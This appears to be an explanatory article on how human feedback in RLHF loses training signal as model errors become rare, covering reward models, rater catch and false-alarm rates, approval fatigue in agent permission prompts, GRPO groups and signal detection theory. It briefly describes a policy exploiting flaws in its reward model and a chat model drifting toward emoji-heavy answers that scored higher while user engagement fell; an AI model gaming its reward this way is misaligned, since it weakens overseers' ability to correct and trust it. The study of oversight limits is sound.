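# How human feedback loses its training signal when AI errors become rare

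## How human ratings train a model, and where the signal comes from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its output. Developers use it for qualities that they cannot easily state as a formula or check by machine, such as whether an explanation is clear or a piece of advice is sound. It has been a standard part of training chatbots since OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022. The method works only to the extent that people notice which answers are bad. As a model improves, people see fewer bad answers, and people who rarely see errors tend to miss a larger share of them.

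### One pass through the loop

Training on human ratings starts with a language model that has already learned to predict text and imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, this model is called the *policy* because it determines the answer to a given prompt. The policy generates two or more answers to the same prompt, and a *rater*, a person who judges model outputs, picks the better of two. Those two answers and a label recording the rater's choice form a *preference pair*.

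Raters can also approve or reject a single answer, for example with a thumbs up or down, or grade it from 1 to 5. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that almost everyone still trains on comparisons, which mark one answer as chosen and the other as rejected, and keeps the grades as supplementary data.

Training takes far more judgments than people can supply, so developers fit a *reward model* to the ratings they have. It is usually a language model with a new last layer that produces a single number, r, in place of the next word. The number should predict how a rater would score the answer. To connect scores with choices, developers use a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

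P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives an example from a public dataset in which someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, another answered Cyril Ramaphosa, and the rater preferred the Ramaphosa answer. Suppose a partly trained reward model scores that answer 1.5 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The gap is 1, so the model gives the rater's choice a probability of sigmoid(1), or about 0.73. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of that probability, called the loss, by widening the gap. Here the loss is 0.31. If the rater had missed the mistake and chosen Zuma, the loss would be 1.31, and training would push the scores in the opposite direction with a gradient nearly three times as large.

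The label does not record why the rater chose an answer. The Ramaphosa answer was also longer and advised checking recent sources, so a rater who knew nothing about South African politics might have picked it for those reasons. Comparisons also don't determine the absolute level of the scores. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73%, so preference pairs rank answers without establishing what score makes an answer acceptable.

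In the last step, the policy generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because the policy may otherwise exploit flaws in the reward model. Direct preference optimization, a popular variant, trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

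The improved model then produces the next batch of answers for people to rate, because ratings are thought to help most when they concern answers from the current family of models (Lambert, *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook). For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta gathered 14 batches, about 1.4 million comparisons in all. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta took a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 versions, during which instruction violations fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. That improvement helps users, but it leaves a rater with 58 violations to find in a thousand responses, down from 266.

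### What a thousand ratings contain

Much preference data concerns tone, length or clarity, so an answer can lose a comparison without being wrong. A wrong answer can also be chosen if the other was worse. A rating provides information about an error only when the error appears in an answer being rated and the rater notices it. The table illustrates this with invented figures for 1,000 answers.

| | Rater flags it | Rater approves it | Total |
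|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Correct answers | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The *error rate* is the share of answers that are wrong, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Psychologists call this rate prevalence. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong answers that the rater flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of correct answers that the rater flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%.

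As far as errors go, the developer is paying for the 80 catches in the top left corner. That number is the volume of ratings times the error rate times the catch rate, so it shrinks if either rate falls. If a better policy makes 20 errors per thousand and raters still catch 80% of them, they catch 16. If the policy doesn't change but the catch rate falls to 40%, they catch 40. If both happen, they catch 8 per thousand, a tenth of what they caught before.

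The two changes also tend to happen together. People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare (the *low-prevalence effect*), so an improving policy can lower the catch rate just by making fewer errors. A missed error also does some harm, because the rater's approval enters the training data as evidence that the wrong answer was good. *Signal starvation* is the state in which ratings carry too little information about errors to improve the model further.

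Meta saw something like the start of this loss of signal in its paid labeling for *Llama 2*. As the model improved, the share of comparisons that raters marked "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply, and the share marked "significantly better" fell. Meta explained that raters now had to choose between two equally good answers. That is plausible, though a rater who overlooked a mistake in one of the answers would also have marked the pair as a near-tie. Either way, the labels became harder to learn from. Meta's baseline reward model agreed with raters on 79.1% of the "significantly better" pairs but only 54.5% of the near-ties, where guessing would give 50%. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues more broadly that annotators' responses range from no signal to a strong one, and that developers should measure how much signal the responses carry before refining how they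 use them.

Developers can raise the error rate again by asking harder questions. Meta did so during the *Llama 2* batches and again for *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), where it made prompts more complex after each round to target areas where the model lagged. The error rate in a rating stream is therefore partly a design choice, and it can differ considerably from the rate users encounter. Harder questions also make rating more difficult. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. This seems most likely when the rater cannot easily check the answer.

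### Why a rising approval rate is ambiguous

The share of answers that raters approve, 87.5% in the table, is the easiest number to watch, but the same share can go with very different numbers of missed errors. Suppose it rises to 92%, so that raters flag 80 answers per thousand instead of 125. The policy may have improved and now make only 40 errors. At the same catch and false alarm rates, raters would then flag 32 errors and 48 correct answers, and miss 8 errors. Or the policy may still make 100 errors while the catch rate has dropped to 35%, so that raters flag 35 errors and 45 correct answers, and miss 65 errors. Or raters may still catch 80 of the 100 errors but no longer flag any correct answers, in which case they miss 20 errors.

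*Approval drift* is a rise in approvals that a fall in errors does not explain. The approval rate alone is not enough to detect it, because that rate depends on the error rate, the catch rate and the false alarm rate.

Raters can also become stricter over time, and one such case provides the best evidence that a raw rate hides changes in raters' standards. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and can vote that both are bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against a mean of 17.1%. Returning voters grew stricter, and newcomers were stricter from their first recorded vote.

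Across the whole site, the rejection rate was 19.4% in the first month and 20.6% in the last, even though the models had improved a great deal. By the ratings of Chen and colleagues, an average model from August 2024 should score about 78% against one from May 2023. Better answers and harsher judging had roughly cancelled out, so the rejection rate alone would have revealed neither change.

The log contains no prompt text, so harder questions may account for some of the rise, but controlling for language, topic and difficulty tags barely changed the estimate. It is also impossible to tell from the votes whether voters demanded more or noticed more. Most of the drift disappeared when the researchers subtracted the monthly changes they had measured on other unchanged models, which cut the average trend for a model from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

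Choices between two answers changed less over time than outright rejections. During 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend. Shifts in raters' standards therefore affect preference pairs less than approve-or-reject labels, although a comparison still fails when the rater misses the one mistake that distinguishes the answers.

### Paid labeling and approval prompts

Professional raters produce the preference data for the most popular language models. Lambert describes a smaller contract, worth around $500,000, in which the buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions and the labels arrive in weekly batches over about six weeks. The buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. Companies also collect reactions from ordinary users, but Nie and colleagues found these reactions noisy even after heavy filtering, and they kept trained annotators'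 preferences as the main reward signal.

An *approval prompt* has a different purpose, which is to let the user decide whether an AI agent may take a particular action. Agents carry out tasks by running commands and editing files, and some ask permission before they act. The prompt interrupts the user in the middle of a project. Clicking "approve" lets the work continue, but the click need not be used to train a model.

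Much of the newest evidence on how closely people check AI output comes from approval prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's later article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives 97%. These high rates could reflect inattention, but they could also reflect the fact that most commands are safe. The increase is also hard to interpret because the models had changed between the two articles, and some users had switched to an automatic check and no longer saw the prompts. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they are able to object, but a plan may contain more to object to than a command does.

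An experiment avoids the ambiguity because the experimenters know which item is bad. For a coding study, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it, and testers did worse late in long sessions.

The experiment resembles preference labeling in that both involve a long run of mostly acceptable outputs, where approval is the easy response, but the analogy is loose in places. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behavior mattered, while paid raters know they are paid for their judgments. No real project was at risk, which may have made testers more careless than they would be with their own files. Each tester saw a single dangerous command with nothing to compare it to, whereas a rater who compares two answers may spot a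 mistake in one because the other contradicts it. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing the prompts with its own automatic check. Together, these differences suggest that paid raters catch more than 13.6% of errors, but the experiment is not enough to estimate how much more.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped the preferences that people had just expressed between texts, and participants did not notice 91% of the swaps. This figure comes from the kind of comparative judgment that reward models depend on, but it is not a miss rate for errors, because participants were not looking for them.

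## What a rating teaches when nearly every answer is right

Even a rater who never tires gives a developer less to learn from as the policy improves, because most answers no longer contain a mistake to catch. With approve-or-reject ratings, false alarms come to outnumber real catches. With comparisons, the rater usually has to choose on something other than correctness because both answers are right. Some training algorithms score the answers in a group against one another, so a group without mistakes can leave the policy unchanged. The calculations below leave out the low-prevalence effect by holding the rater's catch rate and false alarm rate constant.

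### Approve or reject

Suppose raters judge 10,000 answers. They catch 80% of the wrong ones and wrongly flag 2% of the correct ones.

| Error rate | Wrong answers | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are real errors | Share of all answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,600 | 400 | 160 | 91% | 17.6% |
| 2% | 200 | 160 | 40 | 196 | 45% | 3.6% |
| 0.2% | 20 | 16 | 4 | 200 | 7% | 2.2% |

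The raters behave identically in every row. Correct answers increase only from 8,000 to 9,980, so false alarms stay near 200, while catches fall from 1,600 to 16. Below an error rate of about 2.4%, a flag is more likely to be a false alarm than a catch.

The same arithmetic applies when doctors screen healthy people for a rare disease. Epidemiologists use the term "positive predictive value" for the share of positive results that are real, which *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* expresses as true positives divided by all positives. For ratings, this is the number of real errors flagged divided by the total number of flags.

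At an error rate of 0.2%, more than nine in ten of the "bad" labels are false alarms, given to good answers. How much this hurts training depends on whether the false alarms share a pattern. Random false alarms slow learning but roughly cancel out over many ratings. But if raters tend to flag correct answers that contradict a popular belief, the training data contain up to 200 examples of that habit and 16 examples of real errors, and a reward model will learn to penalize those correct answers before it learns to penalize real errors.

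A second rating removes most of the false alarms with little extra work. If the 216 flagged answers go to a second rater who catches errors and raises false alarms at the same rates as the first, that rater confirms about 13 of the 16 real errors and only 4 of the 200 false alarms, so 76% of the confirmed flags are real. This assumes that the two raters make their mistakes independently, which is optimistic if the same answers confuse both. The developer is also left with only 13 confirmed errors. At a 0.2% error rate, raters would have to read a million answers to catch 1,600 errors, the number they caught in 10,000 answers when the error rate was 20%.

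Information theory measures this loss in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. With these raters, a single rating carries about 0.41 bits about whether the answer is wrong when the error rate is 20%, 0.07 bits at 2%, and 0.0075 bits at 0.2%. It takes about 55 ratings at the lowest error rate to match one at the highest. Better raters would help only partly. Even with a perfect rater, the information in each rating would drop from 0.72 bits at a 20% error rate to 0.02 at 0.2%, because a developer who already expects an answer to be right learns very little from hearing that it is.

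### Recovering the error rate from the flags

The share of answers that raters flag is the *apparent error rate*. It mixes catches with false alarms:

apparent error rate = catch rate × error rate + false alarm rate × (1 − error rate)

At a true error rate of 2%, this gives 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0356, or 3.6%. The apparent rate cannot fall below 2% with these raters, because they would flag that many answers even if the policy were perfect. A developer who saw the apparent rate fall from 3.6% to 2.2% might conclude that errors had fallen by about a third, when the policy had eliminated nine out of ten.

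If the developer knows the raters' two rates, a little algebra recovers the truth. Subtracting the false alarm rate from both sides leaves (catch rate − false alarm rate) × error rate on the right, so:

error rate = (apparent error rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

In the example, the estimated error rate is (0.0356 − 0.02) / 0.78 = 0.02. Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical tests in 1978. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it and notes that it fails when the catch rate equals the false alarm rate, because the denominator is then zero and flags contain no information about errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same correction to AI models that grade other models' answers. It estimates the two rates from a calibration set whose correct labels are known.

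The correction is much less useful when errors are rare. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when the difference between the two rates is small. The difference here is large enough, at 0.78, but a small mistake in the assumed false alarm rate can still distort the numerator. Suppose the developer believes that the false alarm rate is 2% and it is really 2.2%. If the true error rate is 20%, the corrected estimate is 20.2%. If the true error rate is 0.2%, the estimate is 0.46%, more than double the truth. At that same error rate, a false alarm rate of 1.8% would put the estimate slightly below zero.

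Estimating the false alarm rate that precisely requires checking many answers. An estimate from 1,000 answers known to be correct has a standard error of 0.44 percentage points, twice the error rate the developer wants to measure. Chance variation in the 10,000 ratings contributes a separate standard error of 0.19 points after the correction.

*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions in conversation, reports a batch in which an automatic judge flagged nothing, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The formula for correcting the apparent error rate works by scaling up the number of flags, so when there are none, the corrected estimate is at most zero.

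### Comparisons between two good answers

A rater comparing two answers has to choose one, so they can't mistakenly flag a correct answer as wrong. The comparison provides evidence about errors only when exactly one of the answers is wrong. If errors are independent, the chance of such a mixed pair is 2 × error rate × (1 − error rate). Pairing up the 10,000 answers gives 5,000 comparisons, of which 1,600 are mixed at an error rate of 20%, 196 at 2% and 20 at 0.2%. The real numbers are probably lower because errors cluster on hard prompts, and a prompt that the policy always gets right or always gets wrong produces no mixed pairs.

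Meta's safety data for *Llama 2* show how much the mixed pairs matter. Raters chose between two answers and marked each as safe or unsafe. In 18% of the comparisons the pair was mixed, with the preferred answer safe and the other unsafe. Both answers were safe in 47% and both unsafe in 35%. A baseline reward model agreed with the raters on 93% of the mixed pairs, but did little better than chance on the rest, agreeing on 56% of the pairs with two safe answers and 59.5% of those with two unsafe ones. Meta had left out pairs in which the rater preferred the unsafe answer, which inflates the 93%, but the gap is still very large.

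What about the pairs in which both answers are right but one is somewhat better? Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, model the chance that a rater labels such a pair correctly:

P(correct label) = sigmoid(β × gap)

The gap is the true difference in quality between the two answers, and β measures how well the rater can tell them apart. A rater with β = 0 guesses, and one with a very large β is almost always right. When the gap is zero, any rater has a 50% chance of picking either answer.

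Sun and colleagues then assume that one model writes both answers, whose quality follows a bell curve with variance σ². The difference between two independent draws has variance 2σ², so the average share of correct labels depends only on the product β²σ². However, the four values they report match a difference with variance 1, 2, 4 and 10, which is half of what their formula implies. Evaluating the formula numerically gives somewhat higher values.

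| β²σ² | Correct labels, as printed | Correct labels, recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.3% | 88.3% |
| 4 | 77.8% | 82.8% |
| 2 | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| 1 | 67.5% | 72.5% |
| 0.25 | | 63.1% |
| 0.1 | | 58.6% |
| 0.01 | | 52.8% |

The correction does not change the trend. If the raters stay the same and the spread of quality (σ) shrinks to a tenth of its original value, the share of correct labels falls from 72.5% to 52.8%. Making up for that drop takes many more raters. When each rater has a 72.5% chance of being right about a pair, a majority of seven independent raters is right about 90% of the time. At 52.8%, reaching 90% takes more than 500 raters.

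Because β and σ appear only as a product, Sun and colleagues conclude that a developer can improve labels by using either more able raters or more varied answers. They propose comparing answers to different prompts, one of several ways to pick better pairs.

A bell curve describes factual errors poorly, though. A policy that is right 99.8% of the time produces many pairs of answers that differ slightly in quality and an occasional pair that differs greatly. In the rare pair with one right and one wrong answer, an attentive rater's label is far more reliable than the average in the table suggests. The bell curve fits the other pairs better, where the answers differ in clarity, depth or tone.

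### Evidence that near-ties are noisy

In Meta's 14 weekly batches of comparisons for *Llama 2*, the share of near-ties rose as the model improved, an early example of narrowing gaps between answers. It rose even though Meta asked for harder prompts, drew the two answers from different model variants and varied the sampling randomness, which should have kept the gaps wide. But the batches also grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 as new raters joined, and the average conversation nearly doubled in length, so it is hard to say how much of the rise came from better answers.

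Meta also tried to get more out of the labels by using the strength of each preference. It changed the reward model's loss to require a wider gap between the two scores when raters had called one answer "significantly better". This raised agreement with raters by 1.6 percentage points on those pairs, where the signal was already strong, but lowered it by 0.2 points on the near-ties, which had become more common.

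A more direct test is to ask the same person twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether people like chatbot answers that draw on stored facts about them. Participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, and three days later ten of them judged a total of 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 34 of the 46 pairs (73.9%) where they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better".

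Suppose each person has a stable preference and reports it correctly with some fixed probability, independently each time. Agreeing with oneself 73.9% of the time then corresponds to reporting the preference correctly about 85% of the time, and 58.6% corresponds to about 71%. These conversions are rough because participants could also answer "about the same" on the repeat, which would count as a change, and they may have remembered some of their choices. With only 75 repeats, the difference between strong and slight preferences could also be due to chance.

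The researchers responded by training their reward model only on the "much better" judgments, which left 291 of the 821 that had passed their quality checks. They had already selected the pairs for large differences, keeping 15 of about 100 candidates per participant, yet only about a third of the judgments were strong enough to use. Discarding the rest makes the labels cleaner but loses a lot of data, and it loses more as answers get closer in quality.

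The best evidence on whether old ratings can substitute for new ones comes from Nie and colleagues at Meta, who tested successive reward models for social chat on batches of comparisons from September to December 2024. When raters judged complete conversations, the September reward model agreed with 72.5% of the labels in its own batch but only 56% to 58% in the next three. When raters chatted with the model and judged each turn, agreement fell from 60.8% to between 50% and 51%, about what guessing would give. A developer therefore cannot collect ratings while errors are common and rely on them after the policy has changed.

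The same table shows no sign of the signal running out. Once the reward models had trained on a new batch, they agreed with 72% to 74% of its labels for complete conversations, with no decline over the three months. For the turn-by-turn ratings, agreement rose from 61% to 67%. But Meta's raters were judging how engaging the answers were, and one reply can be more engaging than another even if neither contains a mistake. The result is therefore little evidence that raters would keep finding factual errors.

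In another experiment, Nie and colleagues had three raters judge every pair. A reward model trained on one randomly chosen label per pair did as well as one trained only on unanimous labels, with both reaching 71% agreement on a test set of unanimous pairs. The noise in the random labels mostly averaged out in training, but noise in the test labels hid most of the improvement. Training raised agreement by about four percentage points on unanimous test pairs, but by only about one point or less on test pairs with a single random label. A developer using the noisier test could easily have concluded that the new ratings had taught the reward model nothing.

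This is encouraging for ratings of style, but noise averages out only if raters are right more often than wrong and don't all make the same mistakes. Nie and colleagues caution that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement. If most raters miss the same error for the same reason, adding more raters reinforces the mistake.

### Style decides when correctness is tied

Suppose a rater compares two answers, gives each one points for correctness and points for style, and picks the one with the higher total. If both answers are correct, they get the same points for correctness, so the choice depends only on style. At an error rate of 2%, both answers are correct in about 96% of pairs. Nearly all of the reward model's training data then compares one correct answer with another.

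In Meta's comparison of Llama 2 with ChatGPT on factual questions, raters sometimes preferred Llama 2's answer for its style when both answers were correct. Meta warned that the win rates on these questions did not measure how often either model made things up.

It is reasonable to prefer the clearer of two correct answers, and users benefit when a policy learns to write clearly. The danger comes from traits that win these comparisons but also make wrong answers more convincing. Confidence is the obvious candidate. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested its effect by instructing models of that time to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. One group of crowdworkers scored the answers from 1 to 5, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive the answers sounded. The researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error.

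The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the shortfall was largest for assertive answers. Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with the overall quality score. Hosking and colleagues say the causal direction is unclear, since good answers may sound more assured. That does not easily explain why the crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive answers. If confident wording hides mistakes, a policy that learns such wording from thousands of comparisons between correct answers will also use it in wrong ones.

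Carelessness does not seem to be the main explanation. In an earlier part of the study, Hosking and colleagues mixed in answers that belonged to a different question, and raters scored them lower than the genuine answer more than 97% of the time. The raters were paying attention, but checking a fact takes more work than noticing that an answer is off topic.

That earlier part also shows how an overall score can fail to reflect rare errors. For 900 answers, the researchers estimated how much each of ten error types lowered the quality rating. Refusing to answer lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less. The error types with no estimated effect were also the rarest, each occurring in under 1% of answers. They included harmful content, which raters presumably did mind.

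The statistical method probably explains part of this. Lasso regression penalizes every nonzero weight, so it drops factors that account for little of the overall variation. With the penalty that Hosking and colleagues chose, and assuming they left the yes-or-no error marks on their original scale, an error present in 1% of answers would have to lower the rating by roughly a full point out of five to get any weight. A reward model is a different kind of model but has a similar problem. It can predict nearly all of its training labels well without learning to recognize an error that decides one pair in 250.

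Developers can filter out some of style's influence. Nie and colleagues discarded pairs that differed too much in length or number of emojis, and they tracked which phrases and formats appeared more often in preferred answers. Even so, their twelfth version used far more emojis than earlier ones. The reward model scored it higher than its predecessor on 70.7% of user prompts, but users' depth of engagement fell by 2.9%.

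Ratings were not the only cause of the emojis. In a separate test, the team removed all emojis from the reward model's input, and the policy's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per answer over 120 training steps. They concluded that the policy was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation.

### Groups of sampled answers

Much recent training scores more than two answers at once. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, the policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, often eight or sixteen. Each answer receives a reward, and the algorithm calculates its *advantage*:

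advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The reward often comes from an automatic check, such as comparing a mathematics answer with the known solution. It can also come from a reward model trained on human ratings, as it did for Nie and colleagues.

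Suppose seven of eight answers are right and get a reward of 1, and the other gets 0. The mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33. Each right answer has an advantage of about 0.38 and the wrong one has an advantage of −2.65, so a single mistake pushes the policy strongly away from whatever led to it. If all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

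If the policy answers a prompt correctly 99% of the time, the chance that all eight answers in a group are right is 0.99 to the eighth power, or 92%. Larger groups are more likely to include a mistake, but 85% of groups of 16 and 53% of groups of 64 still contain none.

At very low error rates, grouping answers makes almost no difference to how much there is to learn from. If 10,000 answers contain 20 errors scattered at random, raters who approve or reject single answers have 20 errors to find. If the same answers are split into 5,000 pairs or 1,250 groups of eight, about 20 of those pairs or groups contain both right and wrong answers, because each error usually falls in a different one.

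*DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, addresses the problem with *dynamic sampling*. It generates answers to more prompts than it needs, discards every prompt whose answers are all right or all wrong, and continues until the batch is full. The team had observed that the share of prompts with only right answers kept growing during training, so each batch contained fewer and fewer useful prompts.

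Adding dynamic sampling to a model that already had the paper's other improvements raised its score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any single step. But each step built on the earlier ones, so the result does not show what dynamic sampling would achieve alone.

The extra sampling can require a lot of computation. *DAPO* used batches of 512 prompts with 16 answers each. If the policy had a 99% success rate on every prompt, filling one batch would take about 3,450 prompts and 55,000 answers, nearly seven times the nominal batch size. Real prompt sets are more mixed and need less extra sampling. *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trained a model to assess image quality, found that 15.75% of its GRPO groups had identical rewards. Dynamic sampling eliminated these groups but required 1.87 times as many sampled answers and 40% more training time. Results improved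 slightly, but the team went back to plain GRPO because of the extra computation. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026) reports a more efficient version that cut the time per training step by 53%.

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) raises a more basic objection. Dynamic sampling usually discards prompts that the policy almost always gets right, so training concentrates on prompts of medium difficulty. This may be the fastest way to raise the average score, but it does little to correct a policy that fails one time in a hundred on an easy prompt, which is the kind of error that remains in a good model.

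### Getting a signal back from solved problems

Two 2026 studies tried to learn from the prompts that dynamic sampling throws away. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) observe that failures on saturated problems are hard to reach but still exist. The strength of the training signal depends on the spread of the rewards, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a success rate p. The spread falls from 0.5 at a 50% success rate to 0.22 at 95% and 0.10 at 99%.

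Kim and colleagues had a small reasoning model answer each of 7,500 mathematics problems 128 times. It solved 2,455 of them every time and another 2,147 between 121 and 127 times. For each problem in the second group, they took one wrong answer, cut it off at nine different points, and measured how often the model reached the right answer when it continued from each point. They kept the opening from which it succeeded closest to half the time. Training on these openings taught the model to recover from a bad start.

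The average score on five mathematics tests rose from 40.6% to 44.5%. Ordinary training on the same 2,147 problems reached 40.7%, so almost the entire gain came from the choice of starting point. Training on an equal number of new problems of medium difficulty gave 44.0%, which suggests that the model could learn about as much from the old problems as from new ones. As a mild side effect, the model became somewhat less inclined to follow correct early steps. The method also left out the 2,455 problems that had produced no failures.

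Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, found a way to use such problems without searching for failures. They trained two small models only on problems that the model had solved in all eight attempts before this training, and instructed the models to write some wrong solutions on purpose. Each group contained two of these wrong solutions and six ordinary answers. If all six ordinary answers are right, each has an advantage of 0.58, and each wrong solution has an advantage of −1.73.

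Over eight tests, the smaller model averaged 28.9 with plain GRPO and 31.5 with the deliberate errors, a relative gain of 9.0%. The larger model's average rose from 38.7 to 41.2, a relative gain of 6.4%. Plain GRPO had already improved the larger model by three points, probably because eight successes in a row do not prove that a model always succeeds. A model with a 95% success rate will succeed eight times in a row about two times in three.

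The contrast between right and wrong solutions seems to matter more than having a nonzero advantage. Yang and colleagues also tried adding imaginary zeros to the rewards, which gives every right answer a positive advantage without showing the policy a wrong one. This helped the smaller model but lowered the larger one's score to between 32.9 and 35.9, well below plain GRPO.

They also tried adding a second score to the correctness reward. If all eight answers are right, GRPO removes the correctness reward when it subtracts the mean, and cancels the weight on the second score when it divides by the standard deviation. The second score then fully determines which answers the policy learns to prefer, however small a weight the developer gave it. Something similar happens in human feedback when a rater compares two equally correct answers and chooses by style.

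The outcome depended on what the second score measured. Scores from a reward model raised the two models' averages modestly over plain GRPO, to 29.6 and 40.2. Scores for how much an answer differed from the others lowered them to 28.0 and 35.1. A reward model trained on ratings rarely gives two answers exactly the same score, so a group it scores will almost never have zero advantage. The policy keeps changing, but in response to small differences the reward model has learned to score, which may have little to do with errors.

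These experiments would be difficult to repeat where people have to find the mistakes. Kim and colleagues could search for failures because a program compared every answer with a known solution. For the 2,147 problems they used, that meant checking about 275,000 answers. Raters with a 2% false alarm rate would have wrongly flagged more than 5,000 of the correct ones. Yang and colleagues avoided the search by using deliberate errors, so the developer knows in advance which solutions are supposed to be wrong. Deliberate errors are useful only to the extent that they resemble the mistakes a model makes by accident.

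## Why people miss errors that are rare

A rater who catches 80% of errors when one answer in five is wrong will probably catch a smaller share when only one in 500 is wrong. Psychologists have studied this drop mostly with X-ray images and simple shapes. Their main explanation is that people want more evidence before they report something they rarely see. This caution makes sense for someone trying to make as few mistakes as possible, but it leads raters to miss more of the remaining errors, which a developer needs to find.

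### Evidence and criterion

Signal detection theory is a mathematical model of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. When a person rates an answer, the model represents their suspicion that it is wrong as a number x. Wrong answers arouse more suspicion on average than correct ones, but the two ranges of suspicion overlap because a true statement can sound odd and a false one can sound fine. The simplest version assumes that x follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for both kinds of answer, centered on −d'/2 for correct answers and d'/2 for wrong ones.

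Two numbers then describe the rater. *Sensitivity*, or d' (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the two centers. It is larger if the errors are more obvious or the rater knows more about the subject. The *criterion*, c, is how much suspicion the rater needs before flagging an answer. A rater who flags every answer with x above c has these rates:

catch rate = Φ(d'/2 − c)

false alarm rate = Φ(−d'/2 − c)

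Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With d' = 2 and c = 0, the rater catches 84% of errors and wrongly flags 16% of correct answers. If c rises to 1, the catch rate drops to 50% and the false alarm rate to 2.3%. The rater can still tell errors from correct answers as well as before but is less willing to flag an answer.

### When missing errors is the accurate choice

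Suppose a rater wants to label as many answers correctly as possible, so that a miss and a false alarm cost the same. The rater should flag an answer whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right. If p is the error rate, Bayes' rule turns this into a condition on the evidence:

p × (height of the wrong-answer curve at x) > (1 − p) × (height of the correct-answer curve at x)

For these bell curves, the wrong-answer height divided by the correct-answer height is e^(d'x). The condition becomes e^(d'x) > (1 − p)/p, and taking logarithms gives the best criterion:

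c = ln((1 − p)/p) / d'

The logarithm is zero at an error rate of 50% and grows as errors become rarer. The table applies the formula to a rater with d' = 2.

| Error rate | Best criterion | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Errors caught in 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 84% | 16% | 4,207 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 62% | 4.5% | 1,241 |
| 10% | 1.10 | 46% | 1.8% | 461 |
| 2% | 1.95 | 17% | 0.16% | 34 |
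| 0.2% | 3.11 | 1.8% | 0.002% | fewer than 1 |

At an error rate of 2%, 200 of the 10,000 answers contain errors. This rater misses 166 of them and makes about 181 mistakes in total, including false alarms. Keeping the criterion at zero would reduce the misses to 32 but add more than 1,500 false alarms. Approving every answer unread would produce 200 mistakes, only about 19 more than the rater makes by reading carefully.

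The catch rate falls less when errors are easier to recognize. With d' = 4, it falls from 98% at an error rate of 50% to 85% at 2%. A rater who catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 2% of correct answers has a d' of about 2.9. If that rater adjusted the criterion to maximize accuracy, they would catch 83% of errors at an error rate of 20%, 54% at 2% and 24% at 0.2%. At an error rate of 0.2%, 10,000 answers contain 20 errors, and the rater would find about 5 of them, compared with 16 at a constant catch rate of 80%.

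The calculation changes if misses are more costly than false alarms. When a miss costs K times as much, the best criterion is:

c = (ln((1 − p)/p) − ln K) / d'

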